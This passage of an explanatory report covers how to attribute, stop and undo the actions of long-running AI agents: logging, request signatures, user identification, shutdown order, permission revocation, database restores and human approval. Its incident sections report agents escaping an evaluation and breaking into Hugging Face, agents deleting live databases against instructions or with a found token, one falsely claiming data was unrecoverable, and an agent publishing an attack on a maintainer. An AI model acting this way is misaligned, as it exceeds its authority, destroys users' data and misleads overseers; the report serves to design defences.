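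In its design for enterprise workspaces, Cloudflare recommends recording model usage, tool calls, consent decisions, the sharing of outputs, and events such as the start and end of execution. This list covers most of the table but omits the agent's version and the memories it read. If the agent retrieves a memory with a tool, the retrieval would appear among the tool calls. A note that the framework inserts into every prompt would appear only in the full text of the model request, so the firm would have to keep that text or record which notes it contained.

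The permission entry should lead to a record of the grant. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that, at a webinar in November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank said such a record should identify the person or organisation represented, whoever granted the authority and whoever is acting. She said it should also state the permitted acts and their limits, whether the actor may act alone, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the actor may delegate the authority further.

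Eichholtzer also rated how well existing government systems can check an agent's authority. They are strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but can only partly establish on whose behalf an agent acts. They are weak at proving that someone may represent a company, and the means to confirm that a specific action is within an agent's authority are still "to be built". She was assessing public services, but the supplier has much the same problem, because verifying Maria's identity would not tell it whether she may buy paper for the firm.

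If an agent keeps its log in its own database, a manipulated agent might alter the log, and deleting the agent would erase it. Cloudflare's recommended design keeps logs of model and tool use outside the workspace, where they are safer. But the agent's Durable Object holds the consent decisions, so the firm should copy those elsewhere before it deletes the agent.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

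If the firm asks the agent why it ordered the paper, the agent will probably give a fluent answer. The model produces that answer from what it can read when asked, and it has no stored record of the computation that led to the order.

Suppose an agent ordered paper in May because of a note saying the office is always short of paper, which it had saved in March from a supplier's sales email. By June, when someone asks the agent why it placed the order, the framework has summarised the old conversation, and the email is no longer in the model's input. The model may answer that stock was low, because that is a common reason to order paper. If the operator has switched to a newer model since May, the explanation comes from a model that had no part in the decision. If the note misled the agent in May, it can also make the explanation wrong.

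Reasoning that the model wrote before the order is more useful because it at least dates from when the choice was made. It is still model output, though, and may omit whatever influenced that choice. Cloudflare tells operators to treat model output as untrusted, and Surapani and colleagues also do not treat the planning agent as an inherently trusted decision-maker.

An explanation can still give an investigator something to check. If the agent's explanation is that it found only two packs left, the tool log should contain a stock check at about that time. Even a complete log shows only what the model had read, not which part of it led to the action. The firm could test whether the note affected the action by running the request several times with the note and several times without it, since a model's answers vary. These runs should have no access to real payments, and they would need the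 version of the agent in use on 12 May.

### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 as a more reliable way for websites to recognise automated visitors. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard for signing web requests, and works as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
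2. When the agent sends a request, the company's software uses the private key to sign selected parts of it, such as the website's name and the time. It attaches the signature and says where to find the public key.
3. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, whoever sent the request had the private key. The website can then apply its own rules for that company's agents.

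An impostor can copy a user-agent string in seconds but would have to steal the private key to produce a valid signature. Signatures also have an expiry time, which limits how long an impostor could reuse a captured request.

The signature protects only the parts of the request that the sender chose to sign. If those include the website's name and the time but not the contents of the order, the supplier cannot use the signature to prove how much paper the agent ordered.

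The signature also doesn't identify the user, because the key belongs to the company that runs the agent. A service with a million customers can sign all their requests with the same key. If the small firm had its own key, the supplier could tell that the firm's agent had placed the order, but the signature wouldn't include Maria's name.

With composable agents, it may be unclear which company's key to expect. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, the chief executive of Browserbase, which provides web browsing for other companies' AI applications, supports Web Bot Auth. If a browser provider signs the requests, the signature may identify the provider and not the company whose agent is using the browser. Similarly, if a host signed for every agent on its platform, the signature would identify only the host to the supplier. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026)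 reports that Cloudflare has proposed a "transitive trust" model for agents that operate through third-party platforms.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay also use Web Bot Auth to authenticate shopping agents, so that merchants can tell approved agents from malicious bots (Lohe and Allen, *Securing agentic commerce*). Cloudflare said in October 2025 that agents built with its Agents SDK would soon be able to use these protocols. A card payment adds evidence about who is paying, but the payer may not be the person or company that instructed the agent.

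A website can recognise an agent and still refuse it access. Help Net Security reports that Cloudflare used to allow all verified bots by default, but that verification now only confirms identity, and access depends on the type of bot and the website's policy. Under defaults announced for 15 September 2026, new websites would block agents on pages that carry advertisements. Cloudflare also keeps a directory of bots and agents called BotBase, which had more than 800 entries by November. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* explains that bots and agents that abuse trust lose their verified status. This gives the companies that run agents a reason to control their users, but a website cannot learn from this which user caused the trouble.

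### One user behind a shared agent

Cloudflare addressed that gap in two posts. *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published on 4 November, presented tools that let website owners see personal agents and manage their access. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published the next day, argued more broadly that agents hide the user from the website. The second post, by Bryan Becker, focuses on agents that run outside the user's own device.

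The post illustrates the problem using the example of Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the shop cannot prove which client authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices that Ezra is guessing passwords for one client, it can ban her, but this also shuts out the other three clients.

Cloudflare bases its proposal on the Intermediation Principle, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. The principle holds that the business relationship between users and websites, and each side's security responsibilities, should remain intact when an intermediary stands between them. A website should therefore be able to recognise users and hold them accountable as if they had visited directly. The agent and the company running it should also be accountable, because an agent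 can do things that no person could.

The proposal, called Trusted Agent Delegation, comes from Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind a proof-of-human credential called World ID. Websites could ask for one of four levels of identification, depending on the risk. The supplier might use them like this:

- "Nothing": the website can judge only the agent. This would be enough for reading a public price list.
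- "Session": the website can link the requests of one agent during one visit. The supplier could end a visit that was overloading its site without blocking the agent's other users.
- "Account": a stable identifier links a user's requests across visits. The supplier could give a regular customer credit, or refuse one who repeatedly disputes orders.
- "Unique": a third party supplies an identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID. The supplier might ask for this before changing who controls an account.

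If a website reports an abusive user, the company that runs the agent must act against that user, much as email providers act on reports of spam. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare plans to require evidence that the company does this before granting verified status. A related tool, already in early access, lets a website block a hashed user ID, a code that software calculates from the user's identifier and that is hard to reverse. The website can block one account without learning the person's name or blocking the agent's other users.

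This arrangement suits consumer products better than the purchasing agent. Cloudflare's examples of personal agents, according to Rijo, are Muse from Meta and dots from OpenAI. A large company runs each of these and can suspend a single customer. The small firm runs its own agent, so a supplier's complaint about the firm's conduct would go to the firm itself. The supplier's only other option would be to approach the host.

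The lower levels also rely on honest record-keeping. A careless or dishonest company could give an abusive user a new identifier every day. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity expect website operators to become suspicious of identifiers without a history, but a genuine new customer has no history either. The "unique" level would make it harder to start again under a new identifier. According to an executive at the company behind World ID, it had more than 40 million users in November, nearly 20 million of them verified in person by the company. Such a credential shows that a human is behind an agent, but not that this person is authorized to buy for the firm.

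The two companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Tools for Humanity issues one of the credentials that would qualify for the highest level, and Cloudflare sells bot controls to websites while also hosting agents. The companies plan to take the work to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Rijo notes that they have not named the members of their coalition, and they have given no dates for the later steps.

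### How long attribution took in two cases

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. They had escaped an internal OpenAI security evaluation, as Observer describes. They were not running on an edge platform. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), together with press coverage and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives this sequence:

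| Date in 2026 | What happened | What became known |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it | That an intrusion had taken place |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out, and moved to contain them | Which company's software was probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood published reports | How many agents took part, and a likely reason |

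OpenAI linked the attack to its agents a week after it ended and four days after the victim had made it public. A fuller account came five weeks later, when METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

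OpenAI had developed the model and was running the agents, so it could examine both. With the purchasing agent, an investigator might need records from the firm, its host, the model developer and the payment service, any of which could refuse to provide them or have already deleted them. A small firm also has far fewer people than OpenAI to read the logs.

The other case began in February 2026, when an AI agent published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts. The text was known to come from an agent, but nobody could say who operated it or on whose authority it had acted. A hosting company would at least have a customer account to check, but there is no host to ask if the operator runs the agent on their own computer.

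### Privacy and disclosure on cause

The identifiers that help a supplier trace a disputed order can also help companies track people. In Zureik's travel example, an agent that shows the same key everywhere lets websites follow where Sarah and her husband go. A central register would let the airline switch off Sarah's agent, but the company running the register would see every booking she made.

The risk of tracking by an identity provider grows when one platform holds the whole chain. SpruceID, an identity company, points out that such a platform can easily attribute actions but also collects a valuable record of how people and organisations use agents. Cloudflare could come close to this when it both hosts an agent and filters traffic for the website the agent visits. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Cloudflare had also launched an identity service, which gives each user a permanent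 web address to assign to their agents. Users can remain pseudonymous.

Websites can limit tracking by asking for no more identification than a task requires, which is the purpose of the four levels. Anonymous credentials can also limit tracking. An issuer checks something about the user once, such as whether they have a paid account, and signs a credential. The user's agent can later prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without showing anything that identifies the user or links one visit to the next. The credential can also limit the number of requests, so the website can stop a flood of them without knowing who sent it. Cloudflare argues for such tools because blocking a whole agent platform would also block honest users "who just want to order pizza".

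Anonymous credentials work well against excessive traffic but would not settle the dispute over Maria's paper. If nobody can link a credential to a person, the supplier can't find out afterwards who placed the order.

Proof, another identity company, goes to the opposite extreme with its x401 system. The user reviews the proposed action and approves it with a biometric check. A hardware-protected key then signs evidence linking the person's verified identity to the approved terms, and the receiving service can check that evidence independently, according to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. If it works as Proof claims, Maria could hardly deny approving the order. But someone who had to do this for every small purchase would leave records of their verified identity with many services.

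A compromise is to let the agent use pseudonyms that a third party can link to the operator's real name. The third party would disclose the name only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. The agent would use a different stable pseudonym with each supplier, so that a supplier could recognise a returning customer but two suppliers could not match their records. If the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer had carried such a credential, he could have sought its operator's name through a court, and other people who publish through agents could have stayed anonymous.

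It is hard to decide who should hold the names and what counts as good cause for revealing them. A government might count criticism as good cause, and the stored names would be an obvious target for thieves. Someone planning abuse could also use an agent without a credential, so the system would deter such people only if websites refused those agents. That would shut out honest users who could not get a credential or did not want one.

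How much identification is reasonable also depends on what the agent is doing. The small firm loses little privacy by identifying itself to its paper supplier, which needs a name and address for the invoice anyway. The supplier usually doesn't need Maria's name, as long as the firm accepts responsibility for the order and keeps its own record of who requested it. Someone whose agent is reading about an illness has much more privacy to lose, and the website's operator has little reason to ask for that person's name.

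## How an agent is stopped and its actions undone

A person can stop an ordinary program by ending its process, but the purchasing agent has no running process for most of the day. Whether it acts again depends on the timers and unfinished tasks in its database, its sub-agents, the tools it wrote for itself, and the credentials that outside services still accept. To stop the agent completely, a person has to deal with all of these. Orders it has already sent will go ahead even after the agent is stopped, and undoing its actions is a separate job.

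### What outlasts the running code

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task may only delay the task. Cloudflare's *Durable execution with fibers* explains that a stored alarm can wake an interrupted agent and start its recovery code even when no user is connected. Think recovers conversations this way by default. It saves the partial answer and can schedule a continuation, according to Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*. Recovery is useful after a routine update by the host, but it may also resume a task that an operator interrupted on purpose.

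A cancelled timer can also come back. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks* describes calls that operators can use to list and cancel timers. But in its sample code, the routine that runs every time the agent starts also sets the daily timer if it doesn't already exist. If an operator cancelled the timer without changing that code, the next email that woke the agent would probably restore it.

Cancelling a running task only works if the task's code checks for a cancellation signal and stops. Cloudflare marks the task as aborted and sends the signal, which the code should check before it does anything visible to the outside world. Code that never checks can still place an order after the operator's screen shows the task as aborted. Deleting an alarm also does not stop code that the alarm has already started.

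Even deleting an agent's data may leave behind its alarm, the timer that wakes it. According to Cloudflare's *SQLite-backed Durable Object Storage*, the command for deleting everything also removes the alarm only if the operator's code has a compatibility date of 24 February 2026 or later. The compatibility date sets which version of the platform's behaviour the code receives. With an earlier date, the operator has to delete the alarm separately, or the platform will wake the agent with its code intact but its stored data gone. A message to the agent's old name could also wake it, because the name leads to an agent whether or not any data is stored there.

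### The order of a full shutdown

Cloudflare's *Agents API* lists separate calls for emptying the agent's queue, aborting sub-agents, deleting them, and disconnecting MCP servers, but it does not specify an order. The order in the table below and most of the powers in its last column are inferred from how the parts work.

| Step | Who normally takes it | Who can act if the operator has disappeared |
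|---|---|---|
| 1. Block payments and withdraw credentials | The operator, in its Gatekeepers and at each service | Each tool provider and the model developer, for their own service; users, for permissions they granted |
| 2. Copy the logs, memory and list of unfinished requests | The operator | The host, for records on its machines |
| 3. Install code that refuses messages, sets no timers and resumes no tasks | The operator | The host can suspend the account instead |
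| 4. Cancel timers, queued jobs and running tasks, and abort sub-agents | The operator | The host, by the same suspension |
| 5. Find out what happened to unfinished requests, and cancel those that have not gone through | The operator, with each outside service | The supplier or payment company |
| 6. Delete sub-agents, saved extensions and databases | The operator | The host, if its terms allow |
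| 7. Watch for further wake-ups and charges | The operator | The host, for wake-ups; the bank or supplier, for charges |

The operator withdraws the agent's credentials first, because this cuts off access even if some forgotten part of the agent keeps running. The operator copies the agent's stored data before cancelling any scheduled work, since cancelling may delete the only record of what the agent was about to do. The operator also has to install new code before cancelling the timers, because the old code could set them again. Installing the new code restarts the agent, which triggers recovery of any interrupted task, so the new code must include a recovery routine that does nothing.

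Blocking payments first can complicate the fifth step. If the agent uses the same credential to place and cancel orders, it can no longer cancel them. A person at the firm would then have to contact the suppliers, unless the firm keeps a separate credential that permits cancellations and refunds but no purchases.

Suppose the firm has closed and nobody answers its email. The host can stop the computing, but a supplier with a complaint may not know which host to contact. Some commitments would also continue after the account was suspended. If the agent had signed up for a monthly coffee delivery, the supplier would keep charging the firm's card, because those charges no longer depend on the agent. The bank could block the card. The best protection is the expiry date in the firm's policy, since the Gatekeepers would refuse all purchases after 31 December without anyone having to remember the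 agent.

### Withdrawing permission from one agent in a chain

Zhou and Zhang point out that how much a revocation prevents depends on how far an action has progressed. Withdrawing an agent's access to a folder stops it from reading the folder in future, but it may have kept copies. Withdrawing the credential used to place an order does not cancel the order if the supplier has already received it, and an email cannot be recalled once someone has opened it.

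Revocation also takes time to reach every service. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest a simple estimate of how many actions can still slip through:

actions after revocation = rate × (caching time + delivery time)

The caching time is how long a service relies on its last check of the permission, and the delivery time is how long notice of the revocation takes to arrive. If an agent sends two orders a minute to a payment service with a caching time of five minutes and a delivery time of one minute, up to 2 × (5 + 1) = 12 orders could go through after the revocation.

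VERA mainly examines which agents should lose access when someone withdraws one delegation. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent and its events agent both delegate price searches to the same research agent, which uses a translation agent at another company. The firm then withdraws the purchasing agent's delegation to the research agent.

A common approach, called a tree cascade, stops the research agent and everything below it. The events agent would lose its price searches for no reason. Under the VERA rule, an agent keeps access as long as at least one valid chain of delegations still connects it to a trusted starting point, here the firm. Liu and colleagues write the set of agents that should lose access as

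T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

where G is the whole graph of delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach means every agent that a valid chain connects to a starting point. The backslash means "minus". In the example, the chain through the events agent survives, so T is empty and nobody loses access. The rule applies to one permission at a time. If only the purchasing agent's chain allowed the research agent to read invoices, it would lose that permission and keep the others.

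A revocation can also stop too few agents. If there were no events agent, both the research agent and the translation agent should lose access, but a revocation that covers only the firm's own systems would stop only the research agent.

To measure both mistakes, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, then simulated withdrawing one delegation at a time. In the 320 cases where the affected agent had another valid chain, the VERA rule always preserved its access and the tree cascade always removed it. Across all 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade removed access from exactly the right set of agents in 36% of cases. Revocation within one company's systems did so in 49% and missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed a company boundary.

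VERA's perfect score mostly confirms that the software implements the VERA rule, because that rule defines what counts as correct. The results are also limited because Liu and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and the repeated runs are not independent cases. The tests do show that the simpler methods often go wrong once agents share helpers.

During a shutdown, an operator should compute the effect of all withdrawals together. Suppose the firm withdraws both the purchasing agent's and the events agent's delegations to the research agent. Together, the withdrawals cut the research agent off, but software that checks each one separately and adds up the results would stop nobody, because each withdrawal alone leaves the other chain intact. Liu and colleagues sampled almost 40,000 such sets of withdrawals in random graphs, and adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in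 about 21% of them.

The VERA rule suits agents that need only one party's authorisation. It is wrong for an agent that needs approval from two managers, because losing either approval should stop it. It is also too lenient if an attacker controls the research agent, because a surviving chain would keep the attacker connected. In that case, the firm should withdraw everything the research agent holds. The prototype lets another company check a revocation from signed records without asking a central service, but getting those records to every company quickly remains an unsolved problem.

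#### Leaked tokens

Cloudflare can revoke a leaked API token without waiting for the operator. Its new tokens have a recognisable prefix and a checksum, a few characters that let software test whether a string is a real token. GitHub scans code for these tokens as programmers save changes. When it finds one in a public repository, it notifies Cloudflare, which revokes the token and emails the customer, according to Hutchings and colleagues. If the repository is private, the customer gets a notice and has to revoke the token.

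Older tokens still work but lack the new format. Scanners are less likely to recognise them, so an operator should replace the tokens of long-lived agents. Automatic revocation also stops the legitimate agent using the token, perhaps halfway through an order, and does not reverse anything a thief did before GitHub found the leak.

Customers can also see which outside applications they have connected to their Cloudflare account and withdraw each one's access. This depends on someone checking the list, and Hutchings and colleagues acknowledge that people forget why they granted access.

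### Restoring the agent's own records

Once the agent has stopped, the firm can start undoing its actions. The easier part is restoring the agent's internal records. Cloudflare lets operators restore a Durable Object's database to any point in the past 30 days. The operator chooses a time, receives a bookmark for it and restarts the object, which then loads the database as it was at that time. The operator also receives a second bookmark, for the moment just before the restoration, which can be used to undo it.

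This works only for objects that use the SQLite database system, according to Cloudflare's *SQLite in Durable Objects GA with 10GB storage per object* (2025). Cloudflare recommends SQLite for all new objects, but some older ones use a different kind of storage. D1, the company's separate database product, has a similar feature that is always on and can restore a database to any minute of the last 30 days, according to Cloudflare's *Time Travel*.

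A 30-day restore window would have been too short for the false bank details described earlier, which the agent saved on 3 March and used 42 days later, on 14 April. By then the firm could not have restored the database to its state before 3 March and would have had to correct the entry manually. Delayed errors like this are a particular risk with agents that people rarely check.

A restoration also replaces the whole database, including the parts that were correct. Suppose the firm restores the agent on 20 May to its state on 10 May. The agent loses its record of the paper it ordered on 12 May and may order more. Any timer that the operator cancelled after 10 May returns, because the agent keeps them in the same database. If the agent also kept the month's spending total there, the total would be too low. The payment Gatekeeper's separate total would stay correct, which is another reason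 to keep that total outside the agent.

Sub-agents and memory services keep their own data, which would still reflect events up to 20 May. Before letting a restored agent run again, the operator should compare its records with those of the suppliers and its sub-agents.

### Effects outside the agent

Restoring a database does not undo what an agent has already done at a warehouse, at a bank or in someone's inbox. The firm's options for dealing with these outside effects depend on the action, the other party's terms and how quickly someone notices. Some effects are reversible, some are compensable (a new action can offset them), and some are permanent.

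| Action by the purchasing agent | Type | What the firm can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves a wrong price | Internal | Correct or restore the record | Orders based on the price |
| Orders paper that has not shipped | Reversible, if the supplier allows it | Cancel the order | A cancelled order in the supplier's records |
| Orders paper that has arrived | Compensable | Return it for a refund | Postage and staff time |
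| Pays a genuine invoice twice | Compensable | Ask for a refund or credit | The firm is short of money until it arrives |
| Pays a fraudster | Often permanent | Ask the bank to recall the payment | The loss, if the money has gone |
| Deletes an invoice from the accounting system | Reversible with a backup, otherwise permanent | Restore the invoice | Work done while it was missing |
| Emails one supplier's confidential price to a competitor | Permanent | Ask the recipient to delete it | The competitor knows the price |

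The same order can move down the table within days. Cancelling the paper may be free on Monday, cost return postage on Thursday, and be impossible once someone has opened the packs. So the firm should start the fifth step of the shutdown, finding unfinished requests, before it has worked out what went wrong.

After a timeout, the firm can't tell whether there is an order to cancel. Zhou and Zhang recommend basing recovery on whether each service can cancel a request, recognise a duplicate, or report whether a request went through. If the service recognises duplicates, the firm can safely try again but may not learn whether the first attempt succeeded. If the supplier offers none of these functions, the firm has to telephone the supplier and should count the money as spent until it has an answer.

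### Compensating actions and sagas

Database researchers dealt with a similar problem in the 1980s. A database can usually undo an unfinished transaction completely, but it may have to lock the records involved until the transaction ends. For a task lasting hours, this would block everyone else. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a solution in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. They divided a long task into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and paired each with a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on, that offsets it. The system then aims for one of two outcomes:

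T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ (everything succeeds)

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁ (the task fails after step j, and the system compensates in reverse order)

Suppose the purchasing agent buys a desk. It reserves 400 dollars of the budget (T₁), orders the desk (T₂) and tries to book someone to assemble it (T₃). The booking fails because no assembler is available, so the agent cancels the desk order (C₂) and then releases the reservation (C₁). If the supplier charges 30 dollars for the cancellation, the agent should release only 370 dollars. The saga has ended properly, but compensation has not restored the earlier state, since the firm is 30 dollars poorer.

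Compensating actions, like any others, can fail or run twice. If the agent repeats a refund request after a restart, it might produce two refunds, so the request needs protection against duplicates as much as the original payment did.

Zhou and Zhang argue that sagas alone are not enough for AI agents. If an agent makes a new plan after a timeout, the compensations written for the original plan no longer match what the agent did. Also, no compensating action can take back a disclosure.

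Researchers have built undo into some agents. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. If a repair makes the service worse, the system reverses it before trying another. On two standard collections of test faults, the system's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. This suggests that undo can make an agent more useful as well as safer, because the agent can try a repair and reverse it if the result is bad. But these agents worked on computer systems that software could restore to an earlier state. A refund requires the supplier's agreement, so the result is weak evidence about purchases.

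Another approach is to keep uncertain work away from the real system until it passes a check. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called APPA that checks tool calls before they run and can continue blocked work in an isolated branch. The purchasing agent could prepare a month's orders this way and send none until they pass, so any discarded drafts would not need refunds.

### When recovery repeats the work

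Recovery after a crash can itself cause harm. Cloudflare says that updates and restarts interrupt a Durable Object once or twice a day, at unpredictable times, so the recovery code of a busy agent will run often.

Pai and Reznykova's announcement of Project Think includes example code that a programmer could easily misuse. In it, an agent researches a topic in ten steps, saving its findings, the step number and the topic after each one. If the host interrupts the agent, the recovery code restarts the research with only the topic from the saved record, so the agent begins again at the first step with an empty list of findings.

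In a research task, this wastes some time and some payments to the model's provider. Suppose, though, that a programmer used the same pattern to order ten different supplies at 60 dollars each:

1. The agent places six orders, worth 360 dollars, and saves its progress after each one.
2. The host restarts the agent.
3. The recovery code reads the name of the task, "May supplies", and starts it again from the beginning.
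4. The agent places all ten orders.

The firm has placed 16 orders totaling 960 dollars instead of 10 totaling 600. No single order exceeds the 500-dollar limit, and the monthly total may well be under 2,000 dollars, so the payment Gatekeeper would probably not block the duplicates. A second restart before the agent finishes would add more.

An agent that restarts partway through a task can resume from the saved step. The later examples in Cloudflare's documentation do this by saving a list of the remaining steps. But if the agent restarts after sending an order and before recording that it did, it could send the order again.

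Unique request numbers close this gap if the supplier or payment service checks for them. The agent gives each order a number based on the task and the item, such as "May-supplies-07", and uses the same number whenever it retries. When the service receives that number a second time, it returns the existing order instead of creating a new one. The faulty recovery code would then do little harm, because the service would recognise the six orders it resent, and the firm would end up with ten orders. Generating a random number for each attempt would not work, because every retry would look like a new order.

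The agent should save each order's number before it sends the order. Durable Objects help because, according to Cloudflare, they hold back outgoing messages by default until all earlier writes are on disk. If the agent restarts and finds a number with no result, it could ask the supplier about that order or resend it under the same number.

Cloudflare's framework also accepts a key for a whole background job, so that the job won't start twice if, for instance, the same email arrives twice. The key doesn't prevent duplicate purchases within the job, so each order still needs its own number.

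The recovery code needs the same care, because if it fails, the framework keeps the record and tries again at later checks, by default until the task is 24 hours old. A recovery routine that placed an order and then crashed could place it again at every attempt. Operators can also have the code check when the task began and leave old tasks for a person to handle, which makes sense for purchases, since prices and needs may have changed.

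### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosts the software its customers make. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although he had told it to make no further changes.

The agent could do this because its commands reached the live database directly. Lemkin's ban on changes was only text in the conversation, and no software enforced it. The agent then told him it couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost recoverable records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

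The other case, from April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credentials problem while working on a test version. It found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's host.

Crane wrote that PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions, so this one could also delete storage, and Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The backups PocketOS relied on were in the same volume and were deleted with it, leaving the firm with a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data from backups that its customers could not access, and said it had changed the command to delay deletions.

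A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and a separate test database would have prevented the Replit deletion. Both customers recovered their data because the host still had a copy. Cloudflare lists accidental deletions among the mistakes that D1's 30-day history can reverse, so a firm that kept its invoices in D1 could recover from a similar command if someone noticed within 30 days. The firm would still need a copy elsewhere in case an agent held a token that could delete the whole database.

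## Human approval and monitoring of long-running agents

Railway deleted PocketOS's storage volume without asking anyone to confirm. A confirmation request might have saved the data, but only if the person who received it understood what the command would delete and was free to refuse. Persistent agents are harder to supervise this way because they also work when nobody is there.

### Meaningful human control

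The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, defined it through two conditions, which they also apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. If either were different, it would act differently.
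- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

People can control a system through decisions they made earlier, even if nobody is present when it acts. Someone "in the loop" who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but controls very little.

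Both conditions can serve as tests for the purchasing agent. Suppose an employee asks for toner on Tuesday afternoon, and the agent places the order at two in the morning, when a supplier's email wakes it.

To test tracking, the firm could run a copy of the agent without access to real payments and change one thing in each run. In one run the employee withdraws the request at five o'clock, and in another the office has sold the printer. The agent should not order the toner in either case. A record of good purchases would not be enough to pass, because the agent could have made them for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that correctly told wolves from huskies, but did so by the snow in the background. An agent might order paper whenever a supplier sends its monthly advertisement, and its orders would seem sensible as long as the advertisement arrived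 when stocks were low.

To test tracing, the firm would have to name one person who knows what the agent can do before morning and who expects to answer for it. The firm fails the test if no one person has both the knowledge and the responsibility. For example, a contractor who built the agent may know that it sometimes repeats orders after a restart, but consider purchases the office manager's business. The office manager may accept responsibility for purchases but believe that the agent never repeats an order. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

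The two conditions don't specify which reasons are relevant or how reliably a system must respond to them, because both depend on the setting. An agent could also meet both conditions while serving a bad purpose.

### Four ways to supervise an agent

People can approve each action, approve a plan, set standing rules with exceptions, or review the work afterwards.

| Design | What the person sees | What it costs | How it fails |
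|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One proposed action, such as a 180-dollar order | A decision every time, and a delay whenever the person is away | The person stops reading closely, or the danger lies in earlier actions |
| Approval of a plan | The proposed steps, before work begins | One longer decision per task | The agent changes its plan, or a step has effects that the plan leaves out |
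| Standing rules with exceptions | Types of action when writing the rules, then only the exceptions | Time to write the rules and keep them current | A rule doesn't fit a new case, or most rules send the decision back to the person |
| Review afterwards | What the agent did and what came of it | Regular reading of logs, and the cost of undoing mistakes | The harm has already happened |

When a person approves an agent's actions one at a time, reading each request more carefully may not reveal the harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, a request to email a price comparison to a supplier looks harmless unless the office manager approving it also learns that the agent has just copied a competitor's confidential quote into the comparison. A better request would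 say that the supplier will learn the competitor's price.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners mix methods of oversight. They set limits in advance, follow the agent's work as it happens or check the result later, depending on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards suits actions that people can reverse. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its Claude model to classify almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But nearly half of those calls came from software engineering, where work is easy to test before release. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, so the share may be higher for purchasing agents, which send emails routinely.

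### How frameworks pause an agent and resume it

Many frameworks let an agent stop and wait for a person, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several. LangChain's "interrupt" function lets the person approve an action, reject it, or edit it before approving. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an operator set a confidence level below which the agent asks for help. This is useful when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but an agent that has accepted a fraudulent email as genuine may be quite confident.

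AWS's Bedrock Agents can pause for human input in two ways, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The simpler one asks the user to confirm an action. The other, called return of control, lets a person change the action's details or add information before it runs.

A pause that lasts overnight also has to survive hibernation. In the workspace design that Cloudflare recommends, it could work as follows, although the sequence is an inference from how the parts fit together:

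1. At two in the morning the agent wants to place an order that needs approval. It saves the exact order, sends the office manager a message and goes idle.
2. At 8:40 the manager answers by chat or email, and the host delivers the answer to the agent as a new event.
3. The agent wakes and loads the saved order. The workspace keeps consent decisions and waiting events in its stored state, so nobody needs to have left a browser open.
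4. The agent checks that the order is still valid, then sends or discards it.

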